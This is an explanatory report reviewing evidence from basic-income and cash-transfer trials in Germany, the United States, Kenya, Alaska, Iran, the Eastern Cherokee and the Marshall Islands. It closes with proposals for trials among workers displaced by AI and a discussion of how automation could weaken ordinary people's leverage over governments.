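The German trial that produced the earlier findings on sense of purpose paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 and followed 1,580 others. All were young, lived alone and were not unemployed at the start. Bernhard and colleagues found no change in the share with a job. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and about 3% switched to part-time work. About 3% more recipients took up training or education. The state collected about €90 a month less in tax and social insurance from each recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, although the true loss could be zero.

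WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a statement from one researcher's university, says that the data don't support the idea that people stop working once they are financially secure, and that both the public and academic experts had expected a much larger fall. The German data do rule out large numbers of people quitting work. But with only 107 recipients, the effect on employment could be anywhere within 5 percentage points of zero, a range that includes the 4.1-point fall in Texas and Illinois. The fall in hours is the same in both trials. The German result is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between Germany and the United States than the headlines suggest.

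### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1971, the American government began four experiments with a negative income tax: in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; in rural Iowa and North Carolina; in Gary, Indiana; and in Seattle and Denver. Families were guaranteed a minimum income, and their payments shrank by 30 to 80 cents for each dollar they earned. Participants worked less, and Verho and colleagues note that women cut back more than men. In 1985, the economist Philip Robins compared the four experiments and estimated the average reduction at about two weeks of full-time work a year for husbands and three weeks for wives and single mothers.

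Supporters and opponents of a guaranteed income both misread the experiments' results. In 1970, while Congress was debating President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income, officials published early figures from New Jersey as evidence that people would not work less. By 1978 researchers in Seattle and Denver had reported that recipients worked less and that more of their marriages broke up. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped to design Nixon's plan, concluded that he had been wrong about guaranteed income. In 1990 Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the marriage data and found no increase in break-ups, though the original researchers disputed this.

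Percentages made the fall in work sound larger than it was. A wife who worked 600 hours a year and gave up three weeks, or 120 hours, cut her work by 20%. A husband who worked 1,800 hours and gave up 80 cut his by 4%. From the same data, critics could say that wives worked a fifth less and supporters could say that families gave up a few weeks a year. Families also had a reason to hide earnings, since reporting them lowered the payment. When researchers checked employers' records in Gary, the fall in work looked smaller.

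People also treated the experiments as tests of unconditional cash. A family that lost 50 cents of support for each dollar earned had two reasons to work less: it was richer, and work paid less. Today's pilots leave out the second reason, so their effects should be smaller. But a UBI funded by an income tax would also make work pay less, so in this respect the old experiments are closer to a real UBI than today's pilots are.

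Canada's Mincome experiment began paying families in Manitoba in 1975. The government lost interest and stored the data without analysing most of it. Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson later found that hours fell by only about 1% for men, 3% for married women and 5% for unmarried women. In the small town of Dauphin, every family with a low enough income could claim. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated in 2017 that the share of people in the labour force there fell by about 11 percentage points, and that nearly a third of the fall came from living in a town where others could claim too. A trial that spreads its recipients across a big city would not measure this effect, because a person is less likely to quit when the people they know still go to work.

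### If labour is scarce, and if it isn't

If a payment led everyone in a country to work 5% less, roughly the fall in hours in Texas and Illinois, output would drop by about 2.8%, assuming workers are paid about what they add to output and receive 55% of national income. Some of the loss would fall on people who got nothing in exchange, such as patients waiting longer for treatment. Employers would also have to raise wages to fill vacancies. Landry points out that this rise does not show up in small pilots, because an employer can easily replace a few hundred people. Higher wages would help low-paid workers who stayed and tempt some of those who had left to return.

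If jobs are scarce, a person who quits opens a job for someone else. In a town with 90 jobs and 100 people who want work, four workers could quit and four of the ten people without jobs could replace them. Output and tax revenue would hardly change, but a trial that followed only the four who quit would record a fall in employment.

If AI did nearly all the work and labour received 5% of national income, the same 5% fall in hours would reduce output by only about 0.25%. But Corinth and Mayhew warn that no existing pilot can predict how people would behave in such an economy.

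Labour could also be scarce in some jobs and plentiful in others. If AI replaced accountants before it could wash and dress frail people, a country could have high unemployment and too few carers. If a basic income then led people to work less, little accounting work would be lost, but care homes would have to pay more to keep their night staff, and residents or taxpayers would have to fund the higher wages.

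## What else do the payments change?

Recipients in Texas and Illinois worked a little less but still had about $8,200 a year more than they would have had otherwise. In the strongest American trials, people mostly used the money to buy more of what they needed. The payments brought few of the wider benefits that supporters of guaranteed income had hoped for, such as cleared debts, better health and a better start for children, though cash has done far more in Kenya.

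### Spending and debt

Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues tracked the finances of the 3,000 participants in Texas and Illinois through surveys and credit records (*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, 2024). People on $1,000 a month reported spending $310 a month more than people on $50. Food, rent and transport made up over half of the increase. Gifts and loans to family and charity grew fastest, by 25%, but that was only $22 a month. The $1,000 group's spending also varied less from month to month.

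The real increase in spending was probably larger, because people forget some purchases when they answer surveys. After correcting for this, Bartik and colleagues estimate that spending rose by 56 to 74 cents for each extra dollar received. The upper estimate, added to the 28 cents of earnings that households gave up, accounts for the whole dollar.

Very little of the money became wealth. Recipients got about $34,000 more than the control group over three years. Their financial assets rose by $1,000 to $2,300, but their debts rose by about $1,800, partly because of car loans. These estimates are imprecise, but they rule out a gain in net worth of more than $5,700. Recipients fell behind on debts and went bankrupt no less often than the control group. They felt financially healthier at first, but by the third year they felt no better off than the control group, perhaps because they knew the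 payments were about to stop.

Spending the money may have been sensible. Half of the participants had less than $1,000 in savings at the start, and a better flat or a reliable car may do more for someone in that position than a bigger bank balance. But young people on low incomes mostly chose to spend, so a government that wanted them to own shares would probably have to give them shares they couldn't sell.

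*Cash Rules Everything Around Me* (University of Chicago Urban Labs, 2025) reports a stranger result from the trial in Compton, California. Recipients' households earned $333 a month less than the control group and spent $302 less, while receiving about $500 a month in cash on average. For these figures to add up, they would have had to save or repay more than $400 a month. About half of the participants had stopped answering by the time these figures were collected, so the figures from Texas and Illinois are more believable.

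### Stress and health

Richer people are healthier on average, and many researchers expected cash to improve health by removing constant worry about money. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* describes this expectation and how recent trials have complicated it.

Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, measured the health of the Texas and Illinois participants using surveys, blood tests and official records. Stress and psychological distress fell a lot in the first year, but by the second year recipients were doing no better than the control group. Recipients also found it much easier to afford enough food at first, but no easier by the end. The data rule out an average gain in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations over the whole trial. A gain of that size would move a typical person up about one place in a group of 100.

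Physical health did not improve either. The researchers could rule out even very small gains in people's own ratings of their health, and they found no lasting change in cholesterol, obesity or a blood measure of diabetes risk. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more, which might improve their health later. The trial can't show whether cash prevents deaths, because participants were about 30 years old on average and so few died that even a 79% fall in the death rate would be consistent with the data.

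The mental health gains may have faded for at least two reasons. People may have got used to the money, in which case a permanent UBI would soon stop reducing stress too. But the first year of payments, from November 2020, was also the worst of the pandemic for these participants. If cash relieves stress mainly in a crisis, a permanent UBI would help again whenever a new crisis came. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because everyone started at the same time.

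Miller advises governments that want better health to "start with the policies that are actually about health" (Route Fifty, *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health*, 2024). Health insurance and cheaper medicines have quickly improved many of the outcomes that cash did not. Participants who had been skipping care because of its cost increased their use of it the most. They were also the only group whose estimated health improved, though chance could explain that.

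Older experiments look more favourable. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries* (2024) reviews ten of them and reports improvements in food security, life satisfaction and mental distress, but not in physical health. However, the reviewers rated 25 of their 27 studies at high risk of bias, most often because participants dropped out or because of how researchers analysed and reported the results.

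### Young children

Baby's First Years is the strongest American test of whether cash helps small children. In 2018 and 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line at 12 maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St Paul. They randomly assigned 400 to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20. The researchers planned to make the payments for 40 months but extended them to 76.

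Money could help a child by letting parents buy more for the child and spend more time on learning, or by making parents less stressed and so calmer and more attentive. Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth* that, over three years, mothers who received $333 a month spent more on things for the child and more time on early learning, such as reading and telling stories. But the mothers' stress and mental health did not improve.

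*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between the two groups of children at age four on any of seven measures. The researchers tested the children's vocabulary, self-control, early reading skills, spatial reasoning and brain activity, and asked mothers about behaviour problems and diagnoses such as autism or speech delay. By then, the mothers given the larger payments had received about $16,000 and the others less than $1,000. The researchers had predicted a benefit on six of the measures, but the difference was in the predicted direction on only two of those.

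The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, which would move an average child from 50th to about 42nd in a group of 100. The researchers expected at least this much, based on earlier research on tax credits and welfare reforms. The trial could easily have missed a benefit half as large, which could still be worth having.

The pandemic may also have made the payments' effects harder to detect. In 2021 mothers in both groups qualified for about $15,000 in tax credits and relief payments, roughly double the year before. The trial's payments differed by $3,756 a year between the groups, and inflation cut the value of the payments by about 18% over the study. But the extra money and time that parents spent on their children hardly changed before, during and after the pandemic.

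After one year, babies in the better-paid group seemed to have more of the fast brain activity that earlier studies had linked to later thinking skills. At age four, however, the measure the researchers had chosen in advance showed no effect. In *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity*, Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues found more activity in one frequency band, but they had not named that band beforehand as a main outcome.

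The newest result is more encouraging but harder to interpret. *Effects of a randomized controlled trial of unconditional cash transfers* (Raffington, Willems and colleagues, 2026) examined chemical marks on DNA in the children's saliva. A score based on such marks helps predict disease and death in adults. By this score, children in the better-paid group appeared to be ageing 0.17 standard deviations more slowly (uncertainty range 0.01 to 0.32).

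That range only just excludes zero. The researchers had planned four such tests, two on the children and two on the mothers, and the other three did not show the predicted benefit. If cash had no effect, at least one of four independent tests would still come out significant in the predicted direction about one time in ten. The score was also unrelated to the children's health, weight or test results at age four. Raffington and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether the difference will last or what it means for a child.

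Results from older children will matter more. Baby's First Years' *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026) registers predictions for ages six and eight, but by mid-2026 the study's list of publications had no results on child development at age six.

Larger payments did not clearly help older children either. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents who received $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. School records showed no meaningful improvement, though the pandemic disrupted schooling during the trial.

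### Homes for homeless people

The Denver Basic Income Project paid homeless people in one of three ways. Some received $1,000 a month for a year, and others received $6,500 at once followed by $500 a month for 11 months, so both groups got $12,000. The comparison group received $50 a month, or $600 in total. After ten months, nearly half of survey respondents had a home they rented or owned. The share was about as high among those on $50 as among those on $1,000.

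The comparison group received fifty dollars a month, which doesn't pay for a flat in Denver, so something else must explain most of its improvement. People tend to join a trial like this when things are going badly, and many leave homelessness within a year without any cash. The project also recruited through organisations that help homeless people, so participants in every group were in touch with services.

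The loss of participants may also have exaggerated the improvement, because people who had found a home were probably easier to reach for the last survey. Nearly half of the Denver participants had dropped out by the ten-month survey, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs, which calls the results inconclusive. Payments of $1,000 a month brought no significant gain over $50, although with so many dropouts, the trial might not have detected one.

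A smaller trial in Vancouver gave 50 homeless people a single payment of 7,500 Canadian dollars and compared them with 65 others. Recipients seem to have spent fewer nights in shelters. But the researchers screened out people with severe addiction or mental illness, whom cash alone may help less.

Cash also helped people who already had homes move to new ones. In Texas and Illinois, recipients were about 10% more likely to move, but researchers found no evidence that they moved to better neighbourhoods.

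### Three ways to pay a Kenyan village

In 2018, GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, began a trial in rural Kenya that covers 14,474 households in 295 villages. Every adult in a chosen village receives the payment, so the trial is much closer to a UBI than the American pilots are. *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, GiveDirectly's summary, describes three kinds of payment. Researchers compared the villages that received each kind with one another and with villages that received nothing.

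| Payment to each adult | Villages | Received after two years | Total promised | Effect on businesses and income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22.50 a month for 12 years | 44 | $540 | $3,240 | Large |
| $22.50 a month for two years | 80 | $540 | $540 | Noticeably smaller |
| $500 at once | 71 | $500 | $500 | As large as the 12-year payment, or larger |
| Nothing | 100 | $0 | $0 | Comparison group |

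*Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that villages with the 12-year payment gained more businesses, mostly outside farming, and these businesses made more money. People did not work less overall, but they did less work for wages, mostly on other people's farms, and more for themselves.

The two-year payment did least, even though people had received the same $540 as those on the 12-year payment. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of saving and borrowing. If opening a shop costs $300, someone with $500 can open it straight away, while someone on $22.50 a month would have to save every cent for more than 13 months. People whose payments will soon end may also prefer to keep their savings for afterwards. People with ten more years of payments can risk their savings on a shop because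 they will still be able to eat if it fails. Many of them also joined savings clubs, which turn monthly payments into lump sums. If ten members each put in $20 a month, a different member can take home $200 each month.

Lump-sum recipients opened more businesses than people on the 12-year payment and earned more from them, according to OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). A government that only wants people to start businesses should consider one large payment. But the comparison covers 2018 to 2020, when people on the 12-year payment had yet to receive $2,700, and a new business offers little protection in a bad year. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) reports that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, but were still somewhat less likely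 than people in the comparison villages to be hungry, ill or depressed.

### Neighbours and prices

If a payment gives everyone more to spend but shops have no more to sell, prices will rise and the payment will buy less. A few hundred recipients in a big city are too few to test this. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied a different GiveDirectly programme that was large enough. It gave one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages received the money. In the areas with payments, the cash was worth more than 15% of a year's local output.

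Prices barely rose. Neighbours who received nothing also became better off, because recipients spent their money at local shops and hired local people. Each dollar paid out raised local income by about $2.50, or by $2.70 in the 2019 draft. If people spend 71 cents of every dollar they receive locally, local sellers receive 71 cents of the first dollar, spend 50 cents of that locally, and so on. The series 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.36 + … adds up to about 2.45, close to the estimate.

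Output could grow this much because many businesses had spare capacity. A miller who waits for customers half the day can grind twice as much grain without buying another mill. The money also came from abroad, so nobody in Kenya had to pay more tax and spend less. A UBI funded by domestic taxes would add much less to total demand, so it could not be expected to produce $2.50 of income for each dollar. The larger boost to demand also makes the Kenyan payments a tough test of whether such payments cause inflation.

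The result doesn't apply to goods whose supply can't grow. Kenyan villagers with more money could buy more flour and furniture, but if 1,100 households had more money to spend on 1,000 city flats, they would bid up the rent. In the 12-year trial, Banerjee and colleagues also found no change in prices at nearby markets, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise.

### Why cash does more in poor countries

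The Kenyan results are consistent with those from other programmes. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 114 studies of 73 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, cash improved nine of the twelve outcomes measured, including food, income, schooling, children's height and psychological wellbeing. It even increased how much people worked.

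The payments in Kenya are much larger relative to people's incomes than those in America. For a Kenyan at the extreme poverty line of about $400 a year, $500 is more than a year's income, while $333 a month raised American mothers' incomes by 14% to 18%. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar does 75 times as much good for someone living on $400 a year as for someone living on $30,000.

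But the size of the payments can't be the whole explanation, because $1,000 a month raised household incomes by about 40% in Texas and Illinois and still did not improve health. What the money can buy matters too. A few hundred dollars can start a business in a Kenyan village, where people with good ideas often can't get a loan. The same amount doesn't cover the deposit on a shop in the United States, where a new business also has to compete with large chains such as Walmart. Very poor children may also be short of food, so more money helps them grow taller. Most poor American children already get food stamps and public health insurance, and the things they lack, such as a good school or a safe street, cost far more than $333 a month.

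### Do the weak American results count against cash?

People have argued since 2025 about whether these results discredit unconditional cash. *It's not surprising that no-strings-attached cash didn't help kids*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, blames the lack of a work requirement. Tax credits for working parents have raised children's test scores and later earnings, so the article concludes that money helps children when it comes with a reason to work. It concedes that pandemic aid may have hidden some of the cash's effect.

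Baby's First Years can't support that conclusion by itself, because no mother in the trial had to work to receive the money. The tax-credit studies also mostly followed school-age children, not babies. The work requirement may explain the different results, but so could the children's age.

Supporters reply that benefits may appear later. CLASP (2025), an American anti-poverty organisation, adds that tests miss things that matter to families, such as a mother being able to buy her child a birthday cake. That is a fair point about what makes a childhood happy, whatever the test scores. The claim about later benefits is useful only if its supporters will accept evidence against it, so the predictions for ages six and eight are valuable. Santens's *The New York Times Missed the Real Story on UBI and Kids* relies on long-run evidence from other cash programmes, most of which lasted longer than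 this trial has.

Another defence is that cash helps most at moments of upheaval, when a small setback can lead to a larger one. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* makes this argument and includes losing a job to AI among such moments. The first-year fall in stress in Texas and Illinois fits this argument, since it came during the pandemic. But having a baby and being homeless are upheavals too, and neither Baby's First Years nor the Denver trial found clear benefits from larger payments. No large trial has yet started paying people just after they lost their jobs.

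How much the weak results matter depends on the argument for the payments. Some advocates have presented cash as an investment that will pay for itself through healthier adults and more successful children. The American trials are strong evidence against this, at least for payments lasting a few years, so a government should budget for the full cost. Miller and colleagues think recipients may still gain a great deal from being free to buy what they value most. If the purpose is to share the income from automation, the payments achieve their main aim once people can spend the money, even if recipients' health doesn't improve.

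## What do permanent payments show that short pilots cannot?

People in the Texas and Illinois trial knew that their payments would stop after three years. Few of their neighbours received anything, and donors funded the payments. A UBI would continue indefinitely, reach everyone and need public funding. A pilot could therefore make a UBI look better or worse than it would be.

| What a pilot leaves out | How its results could mislead |
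|---|---|
| Lasting plans | Understate the fall in work, since few people change career for a temporary payment, but also miss the benefits of long training |
| Norms | Understate the fall in work if not working becomes more acceptable once everyone gets the payment |
| Wages | Miss pay rises for people who stay in short-staffed jobs |
| Local spending | Overstate the fall in work, because recipients' spending creates jobs |
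| Rents | Overstate what the money buys where housing is short |
| Taxes | Understate the fall in work and overstate how many people gain |
| Politics | Overstate how far people can rely on the money |
| Scarce jobs | Overstate the lost output, because other people would fill the vacancies |

Lottery wins give a rough idea of how people react to lasting income, since a big prize makes the winner richer for life. Corinth and Mayhew cite research in which American winners earned 52 cents less for each dollar of unearned income. Households in the Texas and Illinois pilot earned only 28 cents less per dollar. But lottery winners probably had higher wages to begin with, so permanence may not explain the whole difference.

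Four schemes are closer to a permanent, universal payment than the American pilots are.

| Scheme | Began | Payment | Compared with incomes | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 1982 | $1,200 a person in 2026 | About 7% of total pay, on average over the years | Invested oil revenue |
| Iran | 2010 | 455,000 rials a person each month | 28% of median income at first | Cuts to energy subsidies |
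| Eastern Cherokee | 1996 | $6,000 a year by 2001 | A quarter to a third of average family income | Casino profits |
| Marshall Islands | 2025 | About $800 a person each year | About 11% of GDP per head | A trust fund set up with the United States |

### Alaska and its synthetic twin

In the 1970s Alaska's legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters responded in 1976 by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The original formula paid out about 10% of the fund's total earnings over the previous five years, or half of an average year's earnings. Children get the same amount as adults, and applicants must have lived in Alaska for at least a year.

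Since nearly every Alaskan gets the dividend, researchers can't compare recipients with other Alaskans. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, built a comparison group from other states. To study employment, they used a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota, with the weights chosen to best match Alaska before the dividend began. They used this "synthetic Alaska" to estimate what would have happened without the payments.

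From 1982 to 2014, the average employment rates of the real and synthetic Alaskas differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points (17%) higher in the real Alaska, and married women seem to account for much of the difference. To check whether chance could explain these gaps, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison more than 1,800 times for other states and starting years. Only 2% of these comparisons produced a part-time gap as large as Alaska's, while 94% produced a larger employment gap.

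Local spending might explain why employment didn't fall. Jones and Marinescu value a household's lifetime dividends at about $119,000. Judging by Swedish lottery winners, that much money should lower employment by 1.7 percentage points. But people spend some of the dividend in Alaskan shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. This should raise employment by about one point, leaving an expected net fall of 0.7 points.

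The data are too imprecise to confirm this explanation. The true effect on employment could be anywhere from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so the full 1.7-point fall is possible. The results also depend on the choice of comparison states. When Jones and Marinescu used one mix of states for both outcomes, employment was 3.2 points higher in the real Alaska than in that mix, and the increase in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points.

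Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn did find that the dividend reduced work. Their estimates, as reported by Corinth and Mayhew, imply that 10% more income leads men to work about 1.5% less and married women 1.8% less. Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another, using differences in family size and changes in the dividend from year to year. Any jobs that the dividend created would have helped all Alaskans, so this comparison would miss those jobs. Both studies could be right if individuals worked a little less while local spending created work for others.

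The part-time gap was small in the first few years and grew later, so a three-year trial would have missed the growth. But a dividend of one or two thousand dollars a year can't show what people would do if they could live on the payment. Jones and Marinescu found no good match for Alaska's hourly pay, so they put little trust in their results on earnings, and they did not study rents.

Alaska also does not show the effect of taxing people to fund the payments, because the state repealed its income tax in 1980, two years before the first dividend. But the state could have spent the money on other things, and Jones and Marinescu found tentative signs that it spent less on education than it would have without the dividend.

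### The fight over the size of the dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, cutting the transfer from $1.362 billion to $696 million and leaving each resident with $1,022 (*Wielechowski v. State*, Alaska Supreme Court, 2017). A state senator and two former legislators sued, but the court ruled that the dividend must go through the normal budget process, so the legislature has to approve it every year and the governor can veto it.

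Since 2018, lawmakers have also used the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, according to Bohrer's *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund* (2025). The dividend therefore competes with schools for money. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 a person for 2025, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), and the old formula would have paid about $3,800. Lawmakers settled on $1,000, which they said was what the state could afford while spending more on schools.

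The next year went much the same way. Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,600, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it’s time to file for your PFD* (2026). Budget records from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division show that the House set aside enough for about $1,500 per recipient, but the final dividend was again $1,000. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives the total as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief. Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, reports that the war in Iran had raised oil prices and brought the state extra revenue, and that the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, adjusted for inflation.

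Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, estimates in *The Friday column* that the formula would have paid about $3,900 in 2026. On that estimate, a family of four lost $10,800 whatever its income, which is 27% of income for a family on $40,000 and 2.7% for one on $400,000. Keithley quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called such a cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". An income tax could have raised the same money mostly from richer Alaskans, but the legislature would have had to pass it.

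Alaska has paid a dividend every year for more than four decades, but people could not have counted on a particular amount. In a 2017 survey, 40% of Alaskans said the dividends had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives. That popularity may have kept the payments going, but it did not protect the amount.

### Iran's cash for cheap fuel

In late 2010 Iran cut energy subsidies and began paying people cash instead. *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) reports that the payments reached more than 70 million people and came to 28% of the median income per head.

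Iran's payments left people less than 28% better off because their fuel bills rose too. This makes Iran a weaker test of how free money affects work than the size of the payments suggests. Poor families generally gained more than rich ones because they had used less of the subsidised fuel. In one way, Iran is closer to a UBI than Alaska is, because ending a fuel subsidy works much like taxing fuel and sharing out the revenue.

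Phenomenal World's *COMPENSATION TREATMENT* quotes the study's main finding, that the cash did not reduce hours or the share of people in the labour force. Women and self-employed men worked more. An earlier version of the paper, by Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, noted an exception for young people with weak ties to the job market. It also found that service workers seemed to work longer hours, perhaps because some used the money to expand a business.

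The researchers separated the effect of the cash from other changes by comparing households that joined at different times and households for which the payment was a larger or smaller part of income. One such change was the tightening of US sanctions in 2012, which reduced the demand for labour, as they explain in a summary for IGC, an economic research centre. But all these households faced the same wages, prices and social norms, so even though the payments were nearly universal, the study measures individual reactions to cash, much as a pilot does.

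Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour found in *Cash Transfers and Consumption of the Poor* that the cash also led poor families to spend a larger share of their budgets on food and to eat more food rich in protein and vitamins.

These gains were hard to sustain because the government kept the payment at 455,000 rials a month for more than a decade while prices rose sharply. Inflation of about 30% a year in 2012 and 2013 cut the payment's value by roughly 40%. Alaska's politicians had to vote each year for a smaller dividend, whereas Iran's could let the payment shrink by doing nothing. A law that raises a UBI automatically with prices would prevent this, as long as later governments kept to it.

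### Cherokee children who grew up with the money

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, has shared casino profits equally among its members since 1996. The payments rose from $500 a year to $6,000 by 2001, according to an account quoted by the economist Chris Blattman. By coincidence, researchers led by Jane Costello of Duke University had been following the mental health of local children since 1993, so they had data from before the payments. They could compare Cherokee children with their non-Cherokee neighbours. They could also compare children whose families received the payments for many years while they lived at home with children who were nearly grown up when the payments began.

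Randall Akee and colleagues reported in 2010 that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households led to about one more year of education by age 21 and made 16- and 17-year-olds 22% less likely to have committed a minor crime. Parents did not work less. Cherokee children who had the money for more years had fewer psychiatric disorders and fewer problems with alcohol and drugs as adults. Equitable Growth's *For kids' future, money does matter* describes later research that found effects on children's mental health and personality traits.

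Baby's First Years paid mothers about the same amount, $4,000 a year, and found no clear benefit at age four. The benefits for the Cherokee children in North Carolina showed up in adolescence and adulthood, which is a good reason to keep following the children in Baby's First Years. But the Cherokee results don't show that the same benefits will appear, because most of the Cherokee children were well past infancy when the payments began, and their families had no reason to expect the money to stop.

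Besides raising family incomes, the casino created jobs, and its profits paid for a new school and hospital. The tribe kept children's own shares in a trust and released the money sooner to those who finished high school, which gave teenagers an unusually good reason to stay in school. Some of the extra schooling may be due to that rule rather than to their parents having more money.

### The Marshall Islands' first year

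The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, began paying all its resident citizens in November 2025. Taylor (2025) reports that the scheme, called Enra, includes children. Each person gets about $200 every three months, according to FinanceFeeds' *Marshall Islands Basic Income Initiative Attracts Crypto-Linked Backers*. Santens notes in *The Marshall Islands Just Quietly Implemented the First National Universal Basic Income* that the payment has no means test or work requirement, and compares the amount with GDP per head of roughly $7,500. Iran arguably had a national basic income first, although it paid the money into family accounts rather than to each person separately.

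People can choose a cheque, a bank deposit or a digital wallet called Lomalo, which holds a token tied to the US dollar. The Stellar Development Foundation, which paid to develop the token, says it spares people on remote islands from waiting for a ship to bring cash. In the capital, so many people went to collect the first cheques that the hospital's clinics had no patients, according to *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program* in the Marianas Business Journal.

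The Marshall Islands funds its payments from a trust fund set up under its Compact of Free Association with the United States. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that this exposes the economy to decisions made abroad and to swings in investment markets. Like Alaska's payments, these can't show how people would react to paying for a UBI through higher taxes on their wages.

One year is too short to show effects on careers or children's lives, but effects on emigration could appear sooner. Marshallese citizens can live and work in the United States without a visa, but Enra goes only to residents, so a family of five that left would lose about $4,000 a year. One full-time job at the American minimum wage pays several times that, so the payment probably won't keep many families at home.

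### Paying workers whom AI has displaced

Evidence from Alaska and Iran suggests that a modest permanent payment is unlikely to cause a mass exit from work. Both cases also show that a permanent payment can easily lose most of its value. None of the four schemes tests a payment that is funded by income taxes and large enough to live on, so the main evidence on such a payment still comes from economic models. The effects on wages and rents are also largely unknown, and no government started these payments in response to job losses.

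A trial among displaced workers could fill part of the last gap, since most American pilots chose people who were already poor. An analyst who loses a $90,000 salary at 50 may have savings, a mortgage and skills that employers no longer want. The $1,000 a month paid in Texas and Illinois would replace only 13% of that salary. It might pay for retraining or only delay the move to a worse-paid job.

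Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) draws on San Francisco Bay Area pilots that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. A year of payments can help someone through a job search, but it shows little about how people would live after their occupation has disappeared.

A much larger effort, RAISE US, focuses on training. The nonprofit, founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, has more than $500 million to help workers move into new careers. It is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to Boak (2026) in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

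A programme of that size could afford to test cash as well. If half of displaced workers would find a job without help, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in employment. Paying one group $1,000 a month for three years would cost $57.6 million, about a ninth of RAISE US's money. Other groups could get training or wage insurance of the same value, which would show whether cash helps these workers more than the support governments usually offer.

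Researchers would have to choose whole towns at random, as they chose villages in Kenya, to learn what happens when jobs are scarce. If every displaced worker in a town got the payment, the trial could measure whether total employment fell or the same jobs went to different people. The trial would also need to last much longer than three years, because a laid-off analyst who expects the money to stop will keep looking for work even if there is little to find.

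## Who holds power over people who live on public payments?

Alaska's politicians cut a popular dividend even though most of the adults who receive it can work and vote. If machines did nearly all the work, people living on a public payment could no longer threaten to withhold their labour, and the government would collect little tax from them. The payment might then last only as long as the government, or the owners of the machines, chose to continue it.

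### Why governments look after workers

Suppose a ruler cares only about revenue and taxes all earnings at 30%. Spending $1,000 a year on a worker's education and health raises the worker's output by $5,000, which brings in $1,500 of tax, so the ruler gains $500. If machines reduce the value of that extra output to $500, the same spending brings in only $150, and the ruler loses $850.

Workers can also press their demands by striking. If everyone went on strike for a month, most machines would stop too, so a government that taxed all income at the same rate would lose about a twelfth of its yearly revenue. If machines ran without people and wages made up 5% of national income, the same strike would reduce yearly revenue by about 0.4%.

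Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) after this loss of leverage. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power. Once AI does the work, they argue, revenue will come from AI companies and schools and welfare will no longer bring a return, so governments will have no financial reason to fund schools, even if many parents still want human teachers. Drago and Laine expect most people to depend, at best, on "benevolent charity from powerful actors".

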